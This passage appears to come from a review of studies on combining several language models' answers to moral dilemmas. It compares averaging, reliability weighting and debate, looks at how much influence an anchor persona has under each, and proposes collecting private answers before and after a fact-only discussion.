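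Discussion preserves the reasons behind the models' answers and can correct factual mistakes. If one model misreads who is crossing illegally, another can point this out. Earlier research found that debate improves models' accuracy on factual questions, which have correct answers. A moral dilemma may have no answer that all sides would accept as correct, so a model might change its vote because of a better argument or merely because of pressure to agree.

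The two procedures also give an anchor persona different amounts of influence. In a plain average, the anchor has a fixed weight, and the designer can calculate the result without it. Reliability weights reduce this control, because an anchor with an unusual doctrine loses influence each time it disagrees with the rest. In a debate, the anchor's influence depends on the initial majority, on any member that won't change its answer, and on the tendencies that all copies of a model share. A utilitarian persona may fail to change the majority's answer, and a panel of deontologists may drift toward utilitarian answers even with no utilitarian member.

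A designer can keep some of the benefits of both voting and deliberation by collecting private answers first, letting the models discuss only the facts, and then combining a second set of private answers with a fixed rule. Comparing the two sets would show how much the discussion changed each model's answers. None of these four studies tested this arrangement. All of them used models from 2025 or earlier, so the shifts may be larger or smaller in current systems.
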